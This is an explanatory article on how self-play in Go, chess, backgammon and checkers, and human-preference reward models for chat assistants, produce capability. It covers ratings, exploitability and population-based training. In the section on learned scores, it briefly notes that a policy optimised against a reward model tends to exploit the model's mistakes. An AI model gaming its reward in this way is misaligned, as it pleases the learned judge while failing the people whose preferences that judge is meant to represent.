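# Self-play and human-preference rewards as sources of AI capability

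## Two ways to tell a learning system how well it is doing

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts without being shown the correct action, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. Developers of some of the best-known AI systems of the past decade supplied this reward in one of two ways. Programs for Go, chess and StarCraft played against copies of themselves, and the result of each game served as the reward. For chat assistants, people compared pairs of answers, developers trained a second network to predict which answer people would prefer, and the assistant learned to write answers that this network scored highly.

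A system can learn by playing against copies of itself only if the task has a winner. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, started from random moves and saw no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Many tasks have no such winner. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of two chatbots that each wrote a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Unlike the question of who is president, the question of which poem is better has no right answer, so the second method tries to capture people's preferences.

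### Terms from game theory

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. "Take the centre square if it is free" could be part of a policy for tic-tac-toe. A Go program's policy is usually a neural network that gives each legal move a probability, and a chatbot's policy gives a probability to each possible next word. The reward in chess might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because the system tries to maximise its total reward over the whole game, it can learn to sacrifice a queen for a win twenty moves later.

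In self-play, a learner trains with itself or an earlier version of itself as its opponent or partner, as a person might practise chess by playing both sides. Most of the famous cases are zero-sum games such as chess, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which two prisoners who both confess serve seven years each, and two who both lie serve two years each. If only one confesses, the confessor serves one year and the liar eight.

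A best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent. The best response to someone who always plays rock is to always play paper. Finding a best response to an opponent that does not change is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives pseudocode for one procedure. For each game, the procedure draws an opponent from a fixed mixture of policies. The learner usually plays the move it rates highest but occasionally plays a random one, and after each move it updates its estimate of that move's value.

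Policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so that no player can gain by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option at random a third of the time. An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. In the prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who confesses serves one year instead of two if the other stays silent, and seven instead of eight if the other confesses. Both therefore confess in equilibrium and serve fourteen years in total, although they would have served only four if both had stayed silent.

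In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is also the policy that does best against a worst-case opponent, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains. It therefore guarantees an average payoff of at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. The guarantee limits losses but doesn't ensure that the policy takes advantage of a weak opponent. For example, a player who chooses among the three moves with equal probability only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, although paper would win every round.

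Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it for a single player as the payoff of a best-responding opponent, minus what that opponent would get at equilibrium. With one point at stake per round, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper gains an average of that much per round. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) instead adds the figures for the two players together, so two published numbers may not be comparable.

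### One formula for chess players and chatbot answers

Exploitability requires a search for the worst opponent. A rating is much cheaper, since it needs only a record of who beat whom. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for paired comparisons, assumes that each player A has one score, f(A), and that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(f(A) − f(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as the difference grows. The Elo system for chess uses the same formula on a different scale, with f equal to the rating multiplied by ln(10)/400. A lead of 400 Elo points therefore makes the difference in f equal to ln 10, so the exponential is 1/10 and the probability is 1/1.1, or about 91% (odds of ten to one).

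A 200-point lead gives a 76% chance of winning, close to the 75% that Silver and colleagues quote. (Their paper prints the constant as 1/400, without the ln 10, but that value would give only 62%.) Their results also provide a rough check of such forecasts. In a tournament at five seconds a move, the larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185, and AlphaGo Master, a sister program that had started from human games, reached 4,858. The 327-point gap implies that Zero would win about 87% of games between them. In a separate match at much slower time controls, Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master.

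The formula also works when A and B are not players. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to one- or two-second clips of behaviour from simulated robots and Atari games. Raters picked the better of two clips, and a network learned scores that would account for their choices. The paper draws the analogy with Elo. For a chatbot, A and B are two answers to the same question. If the network scores one answer 2.0 and the other 0.5, the difference of 1.5 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 82% of the time. Adding ten to both scores would not change this prediction, so a score of 2.0 on its own does not mean that an answer is good. Public leaderboards use the same formula to rank whole chatbots from users' votes.

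The formula fits human opinions less neatly than chess results. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the difference. The predicted chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring option therefore never exceeds 95%. For games and opinions alike, the formula also cannot represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, because it gives each contestant only one score. Paper would need a higher score than rock, scissors than paper, and rock than scissors.

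### Learned scores and checked answers

A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons to give each response a score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a policy to maximise that score. This is attractive because judging every action would take too much of people's time, whereas a reward model can score millions of them. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their system's interactions with its environment, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of a person's time.

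Developers of chat models usually subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the same model before RLHF began. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty keeps the assistant's output close to the kind of text used to train the reward model.

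A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the output, so it needs no reward model. For example, a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, unit tests pass or fail a piece of code, or a script compares the final number in a solution with the known answer.

### What a single number does not explain

RLHF and AlphaGo Zero both used a scalar reward, meaning a single number. Lambert writes that modelling preferences at best compresses a landscape of many dimensions into one scalar. That is a fair criticism of RLHF, but AlphaGo Zero's reward was cruder. The system received +1 for any win, even by half a point, and −1 for a loss, given once at the end of a game that might run to hundreds of moves.

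Besides learning from wins and losses, AlphaGo Zero's network learned to match the move probabilities from its own look-ahead search. These gave it 362 numbers for each position, one for every point on the board and one for passing, which is much more information than a win or a loss. But the search used the same network to evaluate positions, so the only information from outside was the rules of Go and the results of games. AlphaGo Zero and RLHF both use a scalar reward, so that cannot be what separates them.

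One difference between training signals is how many scores they contain. A signal could score accuracy, clarity and tone separately, or keep the preferences of different groups of raters separate. With a single score, the relative weight of accuracy and charm is fixed before the policy receives it, either by a developer or by the data.

The two kinds of score also differ in whether they come from a real outcome or from a learned imitation of human judgement. The rules of Go determine who won, however persuasive the losing position looked. A reward model can be mistaken, and a policy trained to maximise its score will tend to find the mistakes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, stressed this difference when he compared AlphaGo with RLHF. In practice, the distinction is not absolute. To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that its own estimates marked as lost, so some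 of its "outcomes" rested on a learned judgement. Silver and colleagues guarded against error by playing a tenth of the games to the end regardless, and they set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations threw away a winnable game. They could do this because Go has a result to check against, whereas the only way to check a score for the goldfish poem is to ask more people.

The remaining difference is that the opponent in self-play improves as the learner does, whereas a fixed target does not. DeepMind (2017) described a loop in which each slightly stronger version produced better games for the next to learn from. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, use the rating formula to explain why this helps. Once a learner is far ahead of its opponent, it wins nearly every game, and a small improvement hardly changes how often it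 wins. The slope of the win-probability curve falls from 0.25 between equals to about 0.08 at a lead of 400 Elo points and under 0.01 at 800. The learner therefore stops learning from a weak opponent that never changes, while playing a fresh copy of itself restores an even match. The drawback is that, as Zhang and colleagues note, the environment looks unstable to each learner when several train together.

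A reward model does not automatically become stricter as the policy improves, but developers can retrain it between rounds. Christiano and colleagues kept updating theirs on new comparisons while the policy trained, and found that fresh feedback stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Even a retrained reward model differs from an opponent, because retraining moves it towards the raters' judgments, whereas an opponent in a zero-sum game changes in whatever direction makes the learner lose.

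The table classifies four kinds of training by these differences. In the last, proposer-solver self-play, one model invents problems and another, or the same one, learns to solve them.

| Kind of training | One number or several | Real outcome or learned judgement | Moving opponent or fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board-game self-play | One: win or loss | Real outcome, under the rules of the game | Moving: the current or a recent version of the learner |
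| RLHF | One: the reward model's score | Learned imitation of human judgement | Fixed, except when developers retrain the reward model |
| Verifiable rewards | Usually one: pass or fail | Real outcome of a check | Fixed: a set of problems and a checker |
| Proposer-solver self-play | Usually one for each role | Often a check, such as running code; in some versions a model's own judgement | Moving: the problems change as the solver improves |

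In every row, the training signal is usually a single number. RLHF and training on verifiable rewards differ mainly in where that number comes from, so comparing them is the most useful way to find the drawbacks of a learned judge, although their tasks also differ in whether they have correct answers, as arithmetic does and poetry doesn't. Board-game self-play and training on verifiable rewards both use a real outcome, but only self-play has an opponent. AlphaGo Zero differs from a chat model in both the source of the reward and the presence of an opponent, so comparing the two can't by itself show which difference made AlphaGo Zero so strong.

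## How self-play turns wins and losses into skill

### Why a fixed opponent stops teaching

The win-probability curve flattens as a learner pulls ahead of a fixed opponent. If P is the chance of winning and f the learner's score, the slope is

dP/df = P(1 − P).

For a player who already wins 99% of games, this is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, roughly 25 times smaller than the 0.25 for equal players. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a network along the gradient, the direction in which small changes to its parameters raise the reward fastest. A gradient near zero gives the network little to learn from.

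A developer could try to compensate by making larger adjustments, but luck makes it hard to tell which changes help. Suppose a change in play is worth 20 Elo points. Against an equal opponent, it raises the win rate from 50% to 52.9%, and about 1,200 games are enough for the rise to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance. Against an opponent that the learner beats 99% of the time, the same change raises the win rate only to 99.1%, and detecting it takes about 34,000 games.

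A learner gains as little from an opponent that is far too strong as from one that is far too weak. A small improvement in skill changes the win rate as little at 1% as at 99%, so a network that starts with random moves would learn almost nothing from losing to a champion. A copy of the learner is never too weak or too strong. Every decided game also has a winner and a loser, so even two random players produce examples of both.

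### Checkers and backgammon

Programs learned from self-play decades before AlphaGo. Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program for the IBM 704 computer that scored positions with a weighted sum of board features, such as the difference in pieces, and learned by finding better weights. The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights, so the opponent improved along with the learner. If Alpha lost too often (usually three times), the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero, in case learning had got stuck.

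Game results determined when Beta received new weights and when Alpha's largest weight was removed, but not how Alpha adjusted its weights after each move. Alpha made those adjustments by comparing its score for an earlier position with the score it got by looking several moves ahead from the current one, then changing the weights to narrow the difference. Samuel reasoned that even a crude score becomes more trustworthy the further ahead the program applies it. He fixed the weight on piece advantage by hand because, if its sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to get better at giving its pieces away.

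Samuel wrote that a program could learn in eight or ten hours of machine time to play checkers better than its author, which was a modest standard. In a sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he reported that a much improved version still could not outplay checkers masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the work nevertheless gave the false impression that checkers was solved, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years.

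Backgammon was the first game in which self-play came close to the best humans. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that estimated the outcome of a game from the position on the board. It chose moves for both sides by picking whichever led to the best estimate for the side to move. After each move, the training rule changed the network's weights w by

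w(t+1) − w(t) = α [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t.

Y(t) is the network's estimate at step t, and ∇Y(k) is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate at an earlier step k. The constant α sets the size of the weight change, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly a change in the latest estimate corrects much earlier ones. For example, if the estimated chance of winning falls from 60% to 45% in one move, the rule lowers the estimates for the positions that led there. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1). Over many games, information about who won therefore spreads backwards from the final positions to the opening.

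Tesauro was surprised that his backgammon network learned anything from self-play, because it started out playing randomly, and random players take hundreds or even thousands of moves to finish a game that takes people 50 to 60. After 200,000 games against itself, a version given only the raw board position matched the strong intermediate play of Neurogammon, his earlier program trained on games by experts. Tesauro then added board features that he had designed by hand for Neurogammon. Version 2.1, after about 1.5 million games of self-play, lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Forty games are too few to establish that two players are equal in a game with dice, but the result was better than that of an earlier version, which had lost 13 points over 51 games against top players.

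TD-Gammon also improved on expert play. For 30 years, some experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon split its two rearmost checkers instead. Top players tried this in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared. A network that only imitated expert games would have learned the inferior move.

Tesauro thought the dice had helped, because they forced the network into a wide variety of positions. He warned that in a game without chance, a program might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a "horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results". Chess and Go have no dice, so programs that play them need another source of variety.

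### One round of AlphaGo Zero's training

For the first AlphaGo, DeepMind trained one network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through self-play. It trained a second network to predict who would win. Silver (2016) reports that the program won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0. A later version beat Lee Sedol 4–1. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and merged the two networks into one.

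For each position s, AlphaGo Zero's network produces two outputs:

(p, v) = network(s).

The network's first output, p, is a list of probabilities for the possible moves. The second, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is. The network's parameters are random at first, so neither output is useful yet.

Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which examines possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move during training, in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move a with the highest total of

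Q(a) + k · p(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value the search has found after move a, N(a) is the number of times it has tried a, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and k is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the average for each move that led there.

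Suppose only three moves, A, B and C, are legal, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 80 times with an average value of 0.1, B ten times with an average of 0.3, and C ten times with an average of 0. With k = 1, the totals are 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.17 for A, 0.3 + 0.2 × 10/11 = 0.48 for B, and 0.18 for C. The next simulation therefore tries B, although the network gave A the highest probability. If B continues to do well, the counts after 1,600 simulations might be 400 for A, 1,120 for B and 80 for C.

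Dividing each count by the total gives the search's move probabilities, π: 25% for A, 70% for B and 5% for C. The program chooses its move using π rather than p. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks at random in these proportions, and afterwards it plays the most-visited move. It also mixes random noise, with a weight of a quarter, into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it can try moves to which the network gave low probabilities. This randomness serves the same purpose as the dice in TD-Gammon's games.

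Both sides play in this way until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is +1 for every position in which the eventual winner was to move and −1 for every position in which the loser was. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over all moves.

- The term (z − v)² is the squared error in predicting the result. If the network gave the position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the error is 0.8² = 0.64, and training raises v.
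- The sum, with its minus sign, is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. In the example it is about 1.33 before training and would fall to about 0.75 if p matched π exactly. Training therefore makes move B more likely and A less so.
- The last term, with c = 0.0001, discourages large parameters, which helps to prevent the network from memorising its training games.

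The improved network then guides new searches, which usually find better moves than the network would choose alone, and these moves become the next training targets. AlphaGo Zero generated games in batches of 25,000. After every 1,000 training steps, a new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it as the source of games only if it won more than 55%. An equally strong version would seldom pass by luck, because 55% is two standard errors above an even score. However, a new version did not need to be much stronger, since 55% corresponds to a lead of only about 35 Elo points.

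### A target for every move

The final result alone is a poor guide to the quality of individual moves. If White plays 99 good moves and one disastrous one, a loss counts against all 100. It takes a great many games for the bad move to appear in more losses than the good ones. TD-Gammon had the same problem and could use only its successive estimates of the outcome to spread the result over the moves.

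All the positions in a game share one result, apart from its sign, but the search gives each position its own target, a list of move probabilities π. The search tries alternative moves and compares what follows, so π can favour a good move even in a game that the player goes on to lose. In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, and Silver and colleagues updated the network 700,000 times on batches of 2,048 positions. That is about 1.4 billion training examples, or nearly 300 for each game, with some positions used more than once.

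The search gets this detail by applying the rules and evaluating many future positions instead of one. After full training, playing the network's highest-probability move without search earned a rating of 3,055, while the complete program reached 5,185. The network was therefore learning from a much stronger player that used the same parameters. Training also stored in the network some of what earlier searches had found. Even without search, the network was rated only about 90 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion using search.

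Search provides a detailed training signal, but if the network's values are wrong, the search can strongly favor bad moves, and training on π would only reinforce them. Game outcomes correct this. An overrated position leads to more losses than the network predicts, so training on the first term of the loss function lowers v, and later searches avoid the position.

### What AlphaGo Zero's experiments established

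After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the older program used 48. The two programs also differed in network design. Silver and colleagues tested four designs by training each on the same set of self-play games. Residual layers, which add each block's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the move and value networks added about 600 more. A large part of the margin could therefore have come from better network design, so the match does not measure how much discarding human games helped.

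Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games from an online Go server. This network started out stronger and remained better at predicting human moves. On a separate set of professional games, it chose the human move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-play network. Yet within 24 hours of starting training, the self-play program beat the program built on human games. Predicting an expert's move differs from finding the best move, because a network that imitated experts perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

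In the errors Silver and colleagues list, the self-play network was better at predicting who won the professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network. They write, however, that the human-trained network was better at this too. That network had a handicap, because they had given game results only a hundredth of the usual weight in its training to stop it from memorising them.

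The experiment shows that this way of imitating people produced a weaker player, but not that human games are harmful in general. The server's players were amateurs. For each position, the human-trained network was trained on only the move the person had played, while the self-play network was trained on a probability for every move. The human-trained network also wasn't trained further through self-play.

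AlphaGo Master used AlphaGo Zero's network design, search and learning algorithm, but it started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 win over Master is therefore a fairer test of human knowledge, and it suggests that such knowledge was unnecessary and may have held Master back. But AlphaGo Zero dropped both the human games and the handcrafted features, so the result can't separate their effects. The winning version of AlphaGo Zero had also trained for 40 days and 29 million games.

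AlphaGo Zero did not always learn skills in the order people do. After three hours it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner, and by 19 hours its play took account of territory and of which groups of stones would survive. It found several standard corner sequences on its own and later played new variations more often. But it learned late about ladders, long chains of forced captures that are among the first things people learn about Go.

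### The same algorithm in chess and shogi

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) tested whether the method depended on Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, they applied nearly the same procedure to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate network for each. They called the program AlphaZero. The loss was unchanged, except that z could now be 0 for a draw. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. AlphaZero did not, because pawns move in only one direction. It also dropped the 400-game matches between versions and always generated games with the latest network, so the opponent changed continually.

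Each trained program then played 100 games, at one minute per move, against a leading program for its game.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo scored positions with features that people had designed and tuned over years. In chess, Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero 80,000, so AlphaZero's advantage came from examining better positions rather than more of them. Its unbeaten record against Stockfish depended partly on which openings arose. In another 1,200 games that began from 12 openings popular with people, AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. AlphaZero also ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads, so the score is not a comparison of the algorithms alone.

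AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's after four hours of training, but 5,000 TPUs were generating games during that time. That is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on one chip, not counting the 64 newer chips that trained the network.

### What the games made possible

AlphaGo Zero needed no human examples, but it did need the exact rules of Go, which it used to list the legal moves, work out the position after each move in its search, and score finished games. Samuel had chosen checkers partly because its rules are definite and known, and he remarked that many problems of economic importance lack such rules.

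Games are also easy to simulate. At 0.4 seconds per move, and assuming 200 moves per game, the 4.9 million games of the three-day run would take over 12 years if a computer played them one after another. AlphaGo Zero could play them in parallel because copying or resetting a simulated board takes almost no computation. Tesauro foresaw the difficulty of moving beyond games. A program that learns to trade has a limited amount of market history to learn from, whereas a backgammon program can keep generating new games.

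Self-play also needs an indisputable winner. Human Go players often stop once they agree on who controls which territory, but the usual ways of counting are not well defined for a game that stops before the boundaries are settled. For training, Silver and colleagues therefore used Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that gives a definite score to any final position. If the scoring had been wrong, the program would have learned to win under the mistaken rule.

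In 2019, DeepMind relaxed one of these requirements with MuZero. Instead of using the written rules to look ahead, MuZero learned a model that predicted rewards, values and good moves, and searched within that model. It roughly matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. It also learned to play Atari video games, most of them without a learning opponent, so search can provide useful training targets without self-play. But MuZero still had to play real games to train its model, and the real rules still determined the rewards.

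Self-play also relies on the assumption that a new version that beats the last one is generally stronger against other opponents too. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that in a game with cycles, like rock-paper-scissors, a learner can beat each predecessor in turn without becoming stronger overall. In Go, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. Later defeats of superhuman Go programs showed that this does not guarantee good play against every opponent.

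## When improvement goes in circles: training against a population

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by finding the best response to its own previous version. If the first version always plays rock, the second always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the third loses to the first, and the fourth is back where the program started. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, describes such an agent as "chasing its tail".

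No set of ratings can reproduce this loop, because the differences in score around it always cancel:

[f(paper) − f(rock)] + [f(scissors) − f(paper)] + [f(rock) − f(scissors)] = 0.

Three wins in a circle would need three positive differences, which cannot add up to zero. If the three policies meet equally often, the best the Bradley-Terry formula can do is to rate them equally and predict a 50% chance for games whose results are certain. (Majority preferences among chatbot answers can loop too, with the same consequence.)

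### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

Most games mix skill with cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. A game is symmetric if both players choose from the same policies and swapping their policies reverses the result. Chess is symmetric if each pair of players plays twice, once with each colour.

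Let φ(A, B) be policy A's average margin of victory over policy B, so that φ(B, A) = −φ(A, B). In the theorem's strict sense, a game is transitive if every margin φ(A, B) equals the difference between the two policies' ratings, f(A) − f(B). A game is cyclic if each policy's margins average zero over all opponents.

The proof constructs the split by rating each policy by its average margin against all policies, including itself, and then subtracting the rating differences from the real margins. The remainder is cyclic because subtracting a policy's average from its own margins leaves an average of zero.

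For example, suppose A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4, and A beats C by 2. Counting each player's margin against itself as 0, the average margins are 2 for A, 0 for B and −2 for C. These ratings predict that A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2 and A beats C by 4. Subtracting the predictions from the results leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2.

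The split depends on which policies go into the averages. With only rock and paper, paper looks better in every way. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a seemingly inferior policy may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found yet, so a finite set of agents can't show how cyclic a large game is.

Their example of a purely cyclic game is the disc game, in which each player chooses a point inside a circle. The margin is

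φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁,

which equals the two points' distances from the centre, multiplied together and by the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. A point therefore beats any point less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, and wins by most at a quarter turn. Three points spaced evenly around the circle behave like rock, paper and scissors. The best response to any point except the centre lies on the edge, a quarter turn clockwise, so four best responses bring self-play back to the same direction. Smaller steps don't help. The change that most improves a point's margin against its own copy is at right angles to the line from the centre, so the learner just travels around the circle. The equilibrium is the centre, which draws with everyone.

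### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, trains each new policy against the average of all past policies instead of just the latest one. The table shows this method applied to rock-paper-scissors, starting with rock. When two choices are equally good, the learner switches.

| Round | New policy | Rock, paper and scissors played so far | Average payoff of playing rock, paper or scissors against that record |
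|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | −1/4, 0, 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0, −1/5, 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6, −1/3, 1/6 |

Self-play would switch to scissors in round 3, but fictitious play chooses paper again because its opponent is now an even mixture of rock and paper. Against that mixture, paper wins half the time and draws the other half, while scissors wins half and loses half. In round 4, paper and scissors would do equally well, and the learner switches to scissors.

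The largest payoff in each row is the exploitability of the average policy. It falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, reaching 0.01 after 100 rounds. But after round 6, the new policies repeat an endless cycle of three rounds of rock, three of paper and three of scissors. Only the average approaches the equilibrium, so a developer who kept just the newest policy would have one that is no harder to beat than the earlier ones.

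In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy in fictitious play converges to an equilibrium if each response is a best response. However, fictitious play gives the first, nearly random policies the same weight as the latest. In a game that takes thousands of moves to play, a learner can spend much of its training beating opponents it can no longer learn from.

### Responding to an equilibrium

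Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, choose the weights more carefully. The "oracle" is any learning algorithm that can find a good response to a given mixture of opponents. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, describe a procedure in which each player keeps a pool of policies. For a symmetric game, one pool is enough:

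1. Play every policy in the pool against every other and record the results in a table.
2. Treat the choice of a policy as a single move, and compute the Nash equilibrium of the table.
3. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against that equilibrium mixture.
4. Add it to the pool and start again.

In rock-paper-scissors, if PSRO starts with a pool containing only rock, it adds paper. The equilibrium of rock and paper is to play paper every time, so it adds scissors next. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat it, so PSRO has found the exact equilibrium with three policies. In a transitive game, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the strongest policy, and PSRO reduces to self-play. PSRO needs a table of results for every pair of policies, so the table grows with the square of the pool's size. A pool of 900 policies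 has over 400,000 pairs.

PSRO can also stop too soon. Suppose the population consists of three points close to the centre of the disc game. They beat each other only narrowly, but their equilibrium mixture is equivalent to the centre, which no strategy can beat, so PSRO finds no improvement and stops. Three points at the edge would be no safer against a perfect opponent, but they would beat a weak one by a much larger margin.

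Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposed a rectified version. Each policy v that has a positive weight in the equilibrium trains to increase

Σ p(w) · max(φ(v, w), 0),

where p(w) is the weight of opponent w. Setting negative margins to zero means that a policy trains only against opponents it already beats or draws with. Rock, for instance, practises beating scissors and ignores paper. In the disc game this pushes the three points outwards. If rock practised against paper instead, it would become more like scissors, paper would become more like rock, and the three would move inwards until the pool had lost its variety. Working on one's weaknesses is sensible for a single player, but here the population as a whole is supposed to cover them.

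### Blotto and Lotto

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the methods on two games with many cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player divided ten coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area won it, and the player who won more areas won the game. The division 5-5-0 beats 4-4-2, which beats 6-3-1, which beats 5-5-0. In differentiable Lotto, players placed servers on a plane to attract nine customers, who favoured the nearest servers. The score changed smoothly as servers moved, so agents could learn by following the gradient.

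The researchers allowed every method the same number of calls to the learning algorithm. To compare two populations, they let each choose its best mixture of policies against the other and recorded the average result. The rectified method beat the others in both games over a wide range of call limits. Fictitious play and ordinary PSRO performed about equally, and self-play performed worst.

That comparison put self-play at a disadvantage, because it used only self-play's final agent while the other methods could draw on their whole populations. When the researchers kept every agent that self-play had produced, self-play still came last in Lotto, but by a smaller margin. In Blotto it slightly outperformed both fictitious play and ordinary PSRO. Much of the benefit in Blotto therefore came from keeping old policies, regardless of which opponents they had trained against.

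The rectified version has not proved better in general. Liu and colleagues tested it in a game where players choose points on a plane with several separate humps and need to mix among all of them. Exploitability, summed over both players, was 0.549 for the rectified version, 0.547 for ordinary PSRO and 0.132 for Pipeline PSRO, which trains several policies in parallel. Balduzzi and colleagues had themselves warned that the rectified method might fill a population with specialists, each good only at exploiting one opponent.

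### The spinning top

AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly by playing only its best version, which is surprising if cycles are so common. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed an explanation in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for the number of cycles at that level. For games that people enjoy, the shape is widest at middling skill, where many styles of play can beat one another. It narrows near the top, where only a few strong styles remain, and at the bottom, because few strategies lose to all the others.

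"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that the middle of the top, where strategies of similar skill can beat one another in cycles, can be very wide. The proof uses strategies whose opening moves serve as a code. Each strategy sends an identification number, reads its opponent's, and looks up in a shared table which of them is supposed to win. The two then play to produce that result. If both players can send n bits before the result is settled, 2ⁿ strategies can realise any table of wins and losses, including one where they form a single loop and each beats the next.

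In Go, the players could each fill their own half of the board, about 180 points, in any order. There are 180! possible orders, enough to encode more than 1,000 bits. Players can use these bits to signal which strategy they are playing, and the designated loser can then resign. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies with any pattern of results between them. Ten minutes of StarCraft allow at least 36,000 bits.

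No sensible player would use such a strategy. The theorem shows that long cycles exist, but not that a learner would meet them or that cycles become rarer near the top. Czarnecki and colleagues investigated both questions with experiments on nine games. In most of these, they generated about 1,000 agents by varying the depth and random choices of search programs, including some that tried to lose. They then computed the equilibrium of all the agents, put the agents it used into a first cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. Large clusters indicate many cycles. In all nine games, the clusters were largest at middling strength.

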